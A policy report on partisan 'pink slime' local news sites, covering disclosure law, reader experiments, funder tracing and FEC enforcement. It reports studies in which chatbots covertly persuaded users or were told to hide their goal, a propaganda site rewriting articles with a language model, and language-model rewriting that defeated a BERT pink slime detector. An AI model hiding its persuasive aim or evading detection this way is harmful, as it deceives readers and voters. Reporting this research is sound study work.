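The donor notice looks safest. If One Nation spent $20,000 in October promoting the fentanyl article to Alaskans, a court would probably apply exacting scrutiny to the notice. It would start with voters' interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Citizens United*. It would then consider the burden, which is small because four names take up little room and a small ad could link to the full list, as the FEC's rules already allow for its own disclaimer. A group with evidence of threats could ask for an exemption. On tailoring, the spending threshold, limited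 period and local audience resemble features that helped Rhode Island's law survive. The model should also let donors opt out in advance.

If One Nation's largest donor is another nonprofit, the donor notice will give readers only another unfamiliar name. Congress could also require the notice to name that nonprofit's donors, as San Francisco does, but that would be legally riskier because the main appellate ruling in the city's favor drew nine dissents.

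Congress would also have to decide whether to exempt the press. If it does, One Nation will claim to be a news organization. Courts might also widen the exemption. In 2014, the Tenth Circuit held that Colorado, having excused established media from some disclosure, had to treat Citizens United similarly because of its long record of making films.

Covering everyone would be more effective. *The Washington Post* would then have to identify itself on ads for its election stories, though its ads presumably do so already, and it has no donors to list. The burden would be heavier for nonprofit newsrooms, which would have to name their largest donors on any election story they promoted. News organizations would probably sue and cite *McManus*. The government could answer that here the newspaper is the one buying the ad.

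The ownership statement would reach further, because it would cover the Alaska Navigator even if One Nation never promoted an article. But it would also cover a retired teacher who runs an anonymous site about corruption in the county sheriff's office. Since it would apply all year and to every subject, the government couldn't rely on voters' particular interest in information just before an election to justify it. A judge might apply strict scrutiny because the law would single out news publishers and make them speak.

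The statement would probably fail even under exacting scrutiny. It would resemble California's demand that charities name their donors, because it would collect information from thousands of harmless sites to expose a few deceptive ones. Congress could improve the requirement's chances by limiting it to sites that get most of their money from political groups and publish articles about candidates shortly before an election, though no court decision discussed here has approved such a rule for a publisher's own pages.

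A court could well apply strict scrutiny to an AI label, even though the label may seem the mildest of the three because it is short and factual and exposes no donor to harassment. The label wouldn't tell voters who was speaking or who had paid, so it wouldn't serve the interest that courts have accepted in election cases. Supporters could argue that software has no anonymity to protect, but the publisher is still the speaker. After *McIntyre*, it is hard to see why someone who may leave her own name off a truthful leaflet should have to disclose that a language model helped her write it. *Zauderer* wouldn't help the government, because the text is political. The ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* also suggests strict scrutiny, since the court objected to California's compelled labels on political satire.

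The AI label would also be badly tailored to the problem of hidden funding, since it would miss any article that an advocacy group had secretly bought from a freelancer. A ban on passing off software as a named human journalist would fit the deception better, because it would cover Sofia Delgado, the South Florida Standard's invented editor, without affecting outlets that don't mention their use of AI. Even that ban might need to require proof of some harm beyond the lie, because in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

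## What readers do with funding notices and AI labels

Courts accept that voters benefit from knowing who pays for a political message, but experiments are needed to show whether readers notice and use that information. Experiments so far suggest that people react more strongly to learning a message's purpose than to learning that AI wrote it. Hardly anyone has tested a funding notice on a fake local news site, so most of the evidence comes from ads, chatbots and short political messages.

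### How many people visit the sites

Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke, Priyanjana Bengani and Jeffrey Hancock analyzed the web browsing of American adults in the months around the 2020 election. Only 3.7% had visited a pink slime site, according to the Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023), while 36.4% had visited a local news site and 39.1% a known misinformation site. The heaviest reader of pink slime opened ten articles. Nobody in the data opened the stories on topics such as gas prices and professional licenses, which made up well over half of the sites' output. So readers would never have seen most of the AI labels that a law on machine-written news might have required.

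People who lived in areas without a local paper were no more likely than others to visit the sites. Visitors were more likely to be under 30 and to support Biden, though there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions.

Visits probably understate the sites' influence. Penny Abernathy, who studies the decline of local newspapers, told the Local News Initiative that the operators want to publish something so provocative that it spreads on social media. In May 2022, for example, Metric Media's West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was adopting race-based grading. The story went viral, and national conservative outlets picked it up. Browsing records also miss people who only read a headline in a Facebook ad or get a printed paper in the mail.

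Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) reports that operators have spent millions of dollars advertising pink slime sites. Visits to untrustworthy websites in general have nevertheless fallen. Dahlke reported in a conference talk, summarized in Bruns's *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (2026), that 26% of a panel of about 1,100 people visited at least one such site around the 2020 election, and 16% in 2024. His 2020 figure is lower than the earlier study's 39.1%, probably because the two used different lists and periods. Visits to AI-generated sites rose between the two elections but remained rare.

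### Whether readers can tell

The Tow Center (2022) studied how people respond once they are on a site. In June 2021, 90 people in 35 states and Washington, D.C., spent six days using sites from Metric Media and related networks. The researchers chose people interested in local news and didn't tell them the sites were suspected of partisanship.

More than a third of readers liked their site at first, often because it looked professional and had no paywall. By the end, more than two-thirds had a poor opinion of it, mainly because the homepage rarely changed. About half still considered their site trustworthy, fair and balanced, or both. The automated stories put some people off but reassured others, who took columns of figures as a sign of neutrality. "It's just the facts, isn't it?" said a woman in Buffalo. A site that used a language model to publish new stories every day would remove the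 most common reason readers had for disliking it.

About two-thirds of the participants didn't try to find out who owned their site until the researchers asked them to. Many then found only a company name, or nothing. Finding so little almost never changed the minds of those who had judged their site trustworthy and unbiased, although a broken "About" page worried one man a little. Another participant learned that Metric Media was a nonprofit and concluded that it had no political agenda. A notice that describes a funder as a "nonprofit" could therefore make some readers more trusting.

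Two participants discovered that an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, owned their sites. One said the failure to disclose this made him trust his site even less. But both men had been curious about ownership from the start, so they may not be typical. The study gives good evidence of how people reason about these sites, but a sample of 90 volunteers can't establish how common each reaction is among voters.

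Looking like a newspaper may matter less than operators think. In *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, Darr (2023) showed people the same headline attributed to a fake newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Participants found the fake website about as credible as the television station, and the fake newspaper less credible.

Teaching people to look for warning signs helps only a little. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* describes an experiment led by Kevin DeLuca that compared traditional local news sites with algorithmic imitations. Without help, 46% of participants preferred the imitation. Others first received a tip sheet advising them to check bylines and look for information about the site. They used the advice, but 41% still preferred the imitation. The magazine gives no sample size, which makes the five-point difference hard to judge. People may also prefer a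 site without trusting it, for instance because it has fewer intrusive ads.

### Notices about money

A funding notice would save readers the trouble of investigating, but only if they saw and understood it. Research on native advertising, advertising made to look like the editorial content around it, suggests many wouldn't. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, in *Going Native* (2016), showed 242 people a sponsored news article with a disclosure label. Fewer than one in ten recognized the article as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, people noticed labels in the middle of an article more often than labels at the top. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later found similarly low recognition in a larger sample of American adults.

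One Nation's faint footer on the Alaska Navigator would probably do even worse than those labels. The eye-tracking result also raises doubts about New York's bill on AI-written news. The bill would put the AI label at the top of the page, where readers may skip it on their way to the text.

Readers also need to know who is behind the name in the notice. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested this with political attack ads in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015). Ads from an unknown group were more effective than ads from a candidate, perhaps because viewers discount what candidates say about their opponents. When participants also learned about the group's donors, its ads lost that advantage. This result supports putting major donors' names on political messages, as San Francisco does.

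The effect could be larger on a pink slime site because its readers, unlike viewers of an attack ad, may not know that anyone is trying to influence them. Even if they didn't recognize the name after "paid for by," they would learn that a group had bought the article.

A 2026 experiment with chatbots shows how much it can matter to reveal a hidden purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers randomly gave them one of three kinds of disclosure and measured how far their support for the policy rose on a 100-point scale:

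| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. The fuller disclosure cut the effect roughly in half. It also made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

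The fuller disclosure, however, was much more damaging than a "paid for by" line because it quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all of this together, so their study can't show how much of the effect came from the aim, the method or the attempt at concealment. Readers would learn none of these from "Paid for by One Nation" unless they knew what One Nation does. The closest equivalent on the Alaska Navigator would be something like "A group allied with Senate Republicans paid for this article to help Dan Sullivan," but no current federal rule requires a disclosure that blunt.

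### AI labels on written messages

The AI label failed in the chatbot experiment partly because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% in every group realized this. Readers of an article often can't tell whether a machine wrote it, so a label there might have more effect.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive, using 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average change in support differed by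 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, with a margin of error of just under two points.

The label in this experiment gave people new information. About 95% of those who saw the AI label thought AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. But the label didn't affect how much the message persuaded them. Older people showed some sign of reacting worse to an AI author than to a human one, which could matter because they vote at high rates.

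Two features of the design may have weakened the label's effect. The wording "expert AI model" is more flattering than the plain notice New York would require. The researchers also deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. A message about a well-known senator might work differently.

AI labels seem to make people slightly more doubtful about news headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label that called the headline false.

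The AI label lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as ratings of false ones. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabeled. The label therefore slightly penalizes accurate sites that use AI, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. If the Cedar County Ledger, the imaginary AI-written site, labeled everything, the label would give readers as much reason to doubt its school enrollment figures as its two articles praising a Senate candidate. The researchers found no sign that labels made unlabeled headlines more believable or reduced trust in news generally.

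The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, explains much of the skepticism. Some participants received a definition of "AI-generated" before rating the headlines. The table shows the label's average effect on ratings of accuracy and willingness to share, each on a six-point scale.

| What participants learned about the label | Effect on ratings |
| --- | --- |
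| Nothing | −0.10 points |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved the style | No significant effect |

When an AI label comes without an explanation, people apparently assume that no human was involved. That assumption would often be correct under the European rule, which exempts text that a person has reviewed. It would be wrong more often under New York's bill, which may require a label even on an article that an editor has checked carefully.

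The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A reader may rate a headline as slightly less credible and still find an argument in the article convincing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinions of a political message don't necessarily match how much it changes their views. Changes in views matter more for elections, and labels have had less effect on them.

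More detailed labels have drawbacks too. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), one earlier study found that readers trusted articles with an AI label less, even though they considered them accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research on labels and describes news disclosures that also explained human oversight and accountability. These disclosures led people to check sources more, but reduced trust and subscriptions. A regulator would want the extra checking, but an honest newsroom could lose money by encouraging it. One Nation doesn't face the same risk because it has no subscribers.

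### What AI did for a propaganda site

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Russian-linked website, suggests that AI does not make propaganda less convincing, so disclosure of its use may still matter. The website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other websites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

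The operators accidentally published parts of their instructions. According to one note, an article favored Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively. Other notes showed that AI was scoring articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

After the switch, the site's daily output was 2.4 times as high as in its busier period before the switch. The researchers didn't compare it with the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, because that would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more people.

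The researchers also measured the variety of topics. Software estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread across them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about Ukraine scores 0, while one split evenly between Ukraine and gun crime scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, though the site didn't necessarily cover more topics overall. The wider range of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

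To test persuasion, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore got far more material without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility. Because the older articles were copied propaganda, the study doesn't show that AI would match a skilled local reporter.

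### Outside the survey

Most of these experiments paid people to read a message they might otherwise have ignored. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference that makes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

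The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. In another group, which had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation during a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The secret campaign had a smaller effect mainly because it had fewer opportunities to persuade people. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people in the secret group never encountered the topic.

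The 9.74-point effect that Gallegos and colleagues measured is therefore probably far larger than the effect of a typical article on a pink slime site. A notice would also have less benefit, because there would be less persuasion for it to undo. But an operator can buy thousands of ads in a close race, where even a small effect could matter.

Funding notices would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could show Alaskans the article praising Sullivan's work on fentanyl with no notice, with One Nation's name, with the names of its largest donors, or with an AI label, and then ask what they thought of Sullivan and the site. A better version would run the article as real Facebook ads and survey people a week later, because people scrolling through a crowded feed may not read a notice that works in a survey.

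### When the notice doesn't travel

Even an effective notice on a news site may not reach people who get the same information from a chatbot. Minichiello (2026) warns in the news literacy newsletter *The Sift* that pink slime sites are tricking chatbots. Leaving the funder's name out of a chatbot's summary could matter a great deal. The AI label matters little there, because people already know that a machine wrote the answer.

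The small effect in the chatbot field experiment is only partly reassuring. The chatbot's secret persuasion failed largely because few people raised the subject, but someone who asks a chatbot which Senate candidate is tougher on drug crime has already raised it.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it is useful even if most readers never notice or understand it, because reporters, rival campaigns and regulators can use the record. Columbia Journalism Review could report on the Democratic money behind a NorthStar site in Ohio because Meta keeps a public archive of political ads. A rival candidate could name a site's funder in her own ads, and a regulator could compare that name with the funder's filings.

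This is a strong argument for public records, but what reporters discover doesn't automatically reach the sites' readers. By the time of the Tow Center's study, journalists had been exposing Metric Media for more than a year, and *The New York Times* had published a major investigation. Fewer than a dozen of the 90 participants came across any of this reporting when they looked into their sites.

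## How hidden funders are traced and penalized

An agency has to identify a funder before it can impose a penalty. Most of what the public knows about pink slime money comes from reporters and researchers who combined several kinds of records, because no single kind is enough to trace the money to its original source.

| Record | What it can reveal | How soon | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
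| Meta's ad archive | Who bought an ad, roughly what it cost and where people saw it | While the ad is running | At the buyer's name, which may be a shell company |
| Political committees' reports | Donors, payments and the companies that received them | Days to months | At a nonprofit donor, or at a vague invoice |
| Nonprofits' tax returns | Grants and the largest contractors | One to two years | At the nonprofit, because the public can't see its donors' names |
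| State company registries | When a company formed, its agent and sometimes its managers | Soon after it forms | Often at a lawyer or another company |
| Web address and hosting records | When a site began and which sites share a server | At once | At a privacy service that hides the owner |
| Page code and file names | Hidden bylines, contractors and clients | At once, until someone deletes them | Usually at a contractor |

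### A Democratic site and an ad agency's files

The Tow Center used nearly all of these on the Morning Mirror, a site that posed as a local news outlet while promoting Democratic candidates for state legislatures. It named Star Spangled Media LLC as its owner but didn't say who funded the company. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes evidence linking it to Forward Majority, a super PAC that helps Democrats in such races:

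1. Meta's archive listed 90 ads, costing $88,938, for candidates in 34 districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Forward Majority had published a list of 31 priority districts in those states, and 29 of them were among the 34.
2. The site hid its bylines from readers but left them in the page code. The first three articles were credited to David Cohen, which is the name of Forward Majority's co-founder. Almost all the others named a design director at SBDigital, an ad agency that listed Forward Majority as a client.
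3. SBDigital had left draft ads for the Morning Mirror on publicly accessible pages. In 22 of them, the names of image files began with "FwdMaj".
4. Forward Majority's Michigan committee had paid SBDigital about $1.5 million in the fall of 2022. An earlier Star Spangled Media site, the Main Street Sentinel, spent about $1.4 million on Meta ads before that year's election, most of them aimed at Michigan.

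The match between districts is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. Someone who picked 34 of the three states' 533 legislative districts at random would hit only about two of Forward Majority's 31 (34 × 31 / 533). But Democratic groups concentrate on close races, so two groups that never spoke to each other could still choose many of the same districts.

The file names are stronger evidence. The drafts also suggest that the articles existed mainly to give the ads something to link to, since SBDigital had posted 46 of 53 ads before the matching article appeared, in one case 18 days before. But the evidence doesn't show a payment from Forward Majority to Star Spangled Media, and neither Forward Majority nor the agency responded to the Tow Center's questions. The best clues came from mistakes that an agency could avoid by putting a password on its client pages.

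### A Republican network and an amended report

FEC lawyers relied on similar records when they looked into the Illinois papers linked to Dan Proft. They found that the lawyer who had represented Proft's state committee before the Illinois elections board was also the registered agent for LGIS, the papers' publisher. They also used archived copies of the papers' "About Us" pages to find the papers' earlier statements to readers about their funding.

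According to the Federal Election Commission, the state committee's payments to Newsinator in 2016 appear in reports that the committee amended on January 15, 2019, more than two years after the election. Illinois had listed LGIS as dissolved four days earlier. The committee also borrowed more than $325,000 in 2016 from the Illinois Opportunity Project, a 501(c)(4) group that Proft co-founded. The public can see the loans but not who gave the group the money.

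Other investigations stop much earlier. NPR could not find the operator of one network of 37 sites, and reporters who looked into Local Report Inc. learned little beyond its incorporation in Florida. A company registry is of little use when it names only a person hired to receive mail.

### Who owns the company

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who ultimately owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners.

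A Florida company like Local Report therefore has nothing to file under that rule. The original version would have been of limited help, because Congress intended the database for law enforcement and certain other authorized users, not reporters or voters. The database would also have listed a company's owners but not its clients. Metric Media's owners, for instance, are already known, but their names don't show who paid for a particular article.

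### Detecting a style

Software can find suspicious sites without financial records. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could distinguish pink slime articles from genuine local news by their text alone. They drew 40,000 articles at random from Horne and Gruppi's dataset. Removing near-duplicates cut that sample by 76%, but cut the genuine articles by only 10%.

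The remaining pink slime articles averaged about 9 sentences, compared with 23 in real local news. They used more simple sentences and more adjectives, and their vocabulary was narrower. The researchers measured vocabulary with this ratio:

R = V / √N

Pink slime scored 7.26 and real local news 10.16 on a ratio calculated from the number of different words in an article (V) and its total number of words (N). Article length probably explains some of the gap, because the ratio tends to rise as articles get longer.

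The best detector was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which the researchers trained on both kinds of article. They scored it with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged articles that really were pink slime, with recall (R), the share of pink slime that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 100%. Because the test set was about half pink slime, someone tossing a coin would score about 50%.

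The researchers then had language models rewrite the pink slime articles to be longer and neutral in tone, with more varied sentences and vocabulary and fewer adjectives. This removed the features that had made the originals detectable.

| Pink slime articles in the test | Detector's F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Originals | 89% |
| Rewritten by Qwen-7B, a small open model | 61% |
| Rewritten by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% |
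| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 48% |
| Rewritten, after the detector trained on rewritten articles | 74–75% |

A cheap model was therefore enough to make the detector useless. Retraining the detector recovered more than half of the loss, but the retraining used the same kind of rewriting as the test. An operator could switch to a newer model or a different prompt, and models much stronger than those tested are now available.

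Even a perfect detector of this kind couldn't show whether a gas-price story had a political sponsor, because sponsorship leaves no trace in the text. Shahriar and colleagues labeled articles by the outlet that published them, so their detector learned to recognize writing that resembles Metric Media's. It might flag an honest two-person newsroom that publishes short summaries of public data, and would probably miss a well-written article that One Nation had paid a reporter to write.

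Detecting machine-written text could still help investigators decide where to look. If hundreds of supposedly unrelated sites publish articles built from the same template, investigators should check whether the sites share a server, an ad account or an owner. A classifier's score would not prove a violation, so an agency would need records of those links.

### From complaint to penalty

When someone does identify a funder, the FEC has to act on the evidence. A case goes through these steps:

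1. Anyone can file a signed and sworn complaint. The people it accuses get 15 days to respond.
2. The FEC's lawyers study the complaint, the responses and public records. They then recommend whether the commissioners should find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law.
3. If at least four of the six commissioners agree, the lawyers can investigate, and the commissioners can issue subpoenas.
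4. After the investigation, four commissioners must find "probable cause". The FEC then has to spend at least 30 days trying to negotiate a settlement, which usually includes a penalty.
5. If the negotiations fail, four commissioners can vote to sue.

The FEC normally can't subpoena a web host or a bank until four commissioners have found reason to believe a violation occurred, so the complainant has to supply much of the evidence for that vote from public records. This helps explain Napoli's complaint that the FEC encourages opaque ownership.

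In the Illinois case, the complainant filed in October 2016 and the commissioners dismissed the complaint on July 23, 2019, two years and nine months later. The Courier case took about a year and a half, from September 2020 to March 2022. Both cases ended at the third step, without an investigation, long after the elections they concerned.

The penalties are modest for a large political group. The maximum for an ordinary violation is about $25,000 or the amount of money involved, whichever is greater, and roughly double that if the violation was knowing and willful. A group that spent $16,000 promoting an article without a required disclaimer would risk a penalty of about $25,000, probably years later.

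### Nineteen months without a quorum

Since May 1, 2025, the FEC has been unable to get past the second step. It began that year with six commissioners. One resigned in January to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump removed another, the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so. A third left when his term ended on April 30, according to *Federal Election Commission*, a report for Congress (Garrett, 2025). That left three commissioners, and another departure in October left two, both Democrats.

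The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, but never for longer than about nine months. Broussard (2026) explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that the staff kept publishing campaign finance reports, accepting complaints and writing recommendations. But the two remaining commissioners couldn't resolve enforcement cases, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits. Funders in the 2026 midterms knew that nobody at the agency could penalize them before the election.

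By December 2026 the FEC had more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, and roughly a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The backlog may include complaints about that year's new local news sites. The FEC keeps open cases confidential, so the public usually learns of a complaint only if the person who filed it announces it.

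The limit is a particular problem for hidden funding. Suppose a nonprofit secretly pays for articles in October 2022, and the payment appears in a tax return two years later. If someone complains immediately and the case takes as long as the Illinois one did, the commissioners would not decide whether to investigate until July 2027. That would leave about three months for the investigation, the negotiations and a lawsuit.

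Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee approved them in a party-line vote on December 1, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was expected to confirm them on December 7, along with more than 100 other nominees.

The Senate does not appear to have confirmed the two nominees that day. It voted 51–43 to adopt Senate Resolution 979, which lists nominees for other agencies and apparently these two, but the record showed no confirmation, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Senate Adopts En Bloc Resolution Listing CFTC Nominees, 51 to 43*. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains that, under a procedure the Senate adopted in 2025, such a resolution is one of several steps before the vote to confirm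 a group of nominees. Republicans have reason to finish soon because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

Confirming both nominees would give the FEC four commissioners, two from each party, so it could act only if all four agreed. In 2025 the two Democrats and two Republicans then in office split evenly over how to decide who counts as the press. The new commission might resolve many routine cases and still deadlock over pink slime. Greenwood also reports heavy staff losses in the 2026 fiscal year, which would leave fewer experienced people to prepare the cases.

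### Prosecutors and private lawsuits

The Justice Department can prosecute campaign finance crimes even when the FEC lacks a quorum, but it must prove that someone broke the law knowingly and willfully. The most serious violations, involving $25,000 or more in a year, carry up to five years in prison. This threat matters most when a donor gives to a super PAC under someone else's name or a committee files false reports. It matters much less for the usual pink slime arrangement, because a 501(c)(4) group that lawfully withholds its donors' names has committed no crime. Where the law is unclear, as it is on express advocacy and the press exemption, a funder can also plausibly claim to have thought no notice was required.

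A voter must complain to the FEC before suing over a missing disclaimer. If the FEC dismisses the complaint or fails to act within 120 days, the voter can sue the agency. If a judge finds the dismissal or delay unlawful and the FEC doesn't correct it within 30 days, the voter can sue the alleged violator directly. The FEC has trouble making such corrections without a quorum, which gives complainants a chance to bring that second suit. They would need money for both lawsuits and would have to show that the violation had deprived them of information the law entitled them to.

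People harmed by a site in other ways can sue without involving the FEC. The owner of 11Alive, the Atlanta station whose story appeared in full on the Peach State Post, might have a copyright claim. A candidate might sue for defamation over a false article. Either could ask a court to make a web host or an ad platform disclose who paid it, though judges usually want to see a plausible case before they identify an anonymous speaker. The disclosure might identify only the publisher, not the funder.

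### What states have done

State agencies can act faster. The Illinois State Board of Elections admonished Proft's state committee, Liberty Principles PAC, for omitting notices of who had paid, in response to three complaints that also alleged coordination with candidates. The Federal Election Commission cites minutes from March 14, 2016, the day before the state's primary and the month after news coverage of the papers began.

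The board imposed no fine but warned that another violation would bring penalties. Later that year, the papers' websites stopped naming the committee as a funder, so readers didn't necessarily learn more after the warning.

Arizona's campaign finance regulator, the Citizens Clean Elections Commission, avoided some of the FEC's difficulties because the publisher came to it. In May 2024, lawyers for Star Spangled Media asked the commission to confirm that its site, the Morning Mirror, qualified for the press exemption in the state's donor disclosure law. The commission applied the FEC's test from the Courier case, accepted that the site was a news entity, and took the company's word that no candidate, party or political committee owned or controlled it.

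But the commission would not confirm the exemption. The site published very little and disclosed nothing about how it edited articles, so the commission couldn't tell whether the political ones, many of which seemed to draw on campaign material, went through the same process as the rest. It ruled only that it needed more facts, not that the company had broken the law.

By August 20, Star Spangled Media had bought ads for the Morning Mirror in three of the four states on Forward Majority's list, according to Columbia Journalism Review. It had bought none in Arizona, where the list included ten districts. The company may have had other reasons for staying out, but the commission had made advertising there riskier without having to find out who was paying.

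## Who should carry the duty to disclose

When Star Spangled Media asked Arizona to exempt its site, the state's commission had to rely largely on what the publisher chose to tell it. A law could instead require disclosure from the funder, the platform that sells ads for the articles, or the toolmaker (the company whose AI system writes them). The publisher and these three parties differ in what they know, how much disclosure would burden them, how easily they could avoid it, and whose speech the duty might discourage.

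| Who must disclose | What they know | Cost of complying | Easiest way to evade | Speech at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funder | Whose money it is and what it was for | A short form for a donor; tracing for a group with many donors | Buy vaguely described services | Gifts to unpopular causes |
| Publisher | Who owns the site and who buys articles, but often not the original source | Very low for owners' names; higher if it must check its clients | Put a shell company in between | Small and anonymous news sites |
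| Platform | Who bought the ads, the exact price and who saw them | About $200,000 for Meta in one state, by a disputed estimate | Buy through a shell company, or don't call the ads political | Cheap political ads, if platforms stop selling them |
| Toolmaker | Who holds the account and perhaps what they typed | Low for marking images; marks in text are unreliable | Run a downloaded model | Anyone who writes with AI |

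### A million dollars and forty sites

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group without specifying a use. The group pays $600,000 to a company for "media services". The company spends $50,000 on AI-written articles for its 40 local news sites and $200,000 on social media ads for those articles. The articles and ads praise a candidate for governor in the month before the election but never ask anyone to vote.

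That comes to $1,250 in articles and $5,000 in ads per site. The company's other $350,000 could have gone to polling, printing, salaries or profit. The group still has $400,000. Even someone who found the $600,000 payment couldn't tell how much of it was spent on the articles and ads.

If the candidate were running for the US Senate, federal law would require neither a disclaimer nor a report, because nothing here is express advocacy. Meta's rules would put the company's name on the ads, and the group's tax return might list the company as a contractor a year or two later, but the donor's name would not appear anywhere. State laws wouldn't require its disclosure either, because they govern state and local races. Alaska's rules, for instance, don't apply to the Alaska Navigator's articles about Dan Sullivan's Senate seat.

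### Donors who report their own gifts

For state races, Alaska's voters put part of the duty on donors in November 2020. The Ninth Circuit's *Smith v. Helzer* (2024) explains the main requirements:

1. Anyone who gives more than $2,000 in a year to a group that spends independently on candidates must report the gift to the state within 24 hours. The duty also applies if the donor has reason to know that the group is likely to start such spending.
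2. The donor must identify the "true source", Alaska's term for the original source. That is whoever got the money from wages, investments, an inheritance or selling goods or services.
3. The donor must give the group the same information along with the money.
4. The group must name its three largest donors on its ads. If most of its money comes from outside Alaska, it must disclose that too.

A donor who doesn't report can owe up to $1,000 a day. The donor in the example could file 60 days late, after the election, and owe at most $60,000, or 6% of the gift.

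Five donors and two political groups sued, arguing that the donor's report duplicated one the group already had to file and that 24 hours was too short. Their lawyers at the Liberty Justice Center added that no other state makes donors file reports. Alaska replied that only the donor knows where the money came from.

The Ninth Circuit refused to block the rules. It agreed that a donor is better placed than the recipient to identify the source quickly, and noted that the online form is short. The judges wrote that the year-round duty "does give us some pause", but a donor who stops giving has nothing more to file. They were reviewing an early ruling with little evidence in the record, so the challengers could still win later. Judge Forrest dissented on the donor reports because she thought they added too little to justify the burden.

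She has a point about individuals. If a retired doctor gives $5,000 from her savings, her own report would add almost nothing to the group's. Alaska could exempt individuals who give their own money, as the challengers suggested, and lose very little information. But when a nonprofit passes on other people's money, the recipient may not know whose it was.

The US Supreme Court left Alaska's campaign disclosure rules in place in November 2024 (Anchorage Daily News, *US Supreme Court leaves in place Alaska campaign disclosure rules*, 2024). A month earlier, the state's regulator had ordered an investigation into how Families of the Last Frontier, one of the groups that sued over the rules, was reporting its major donors.

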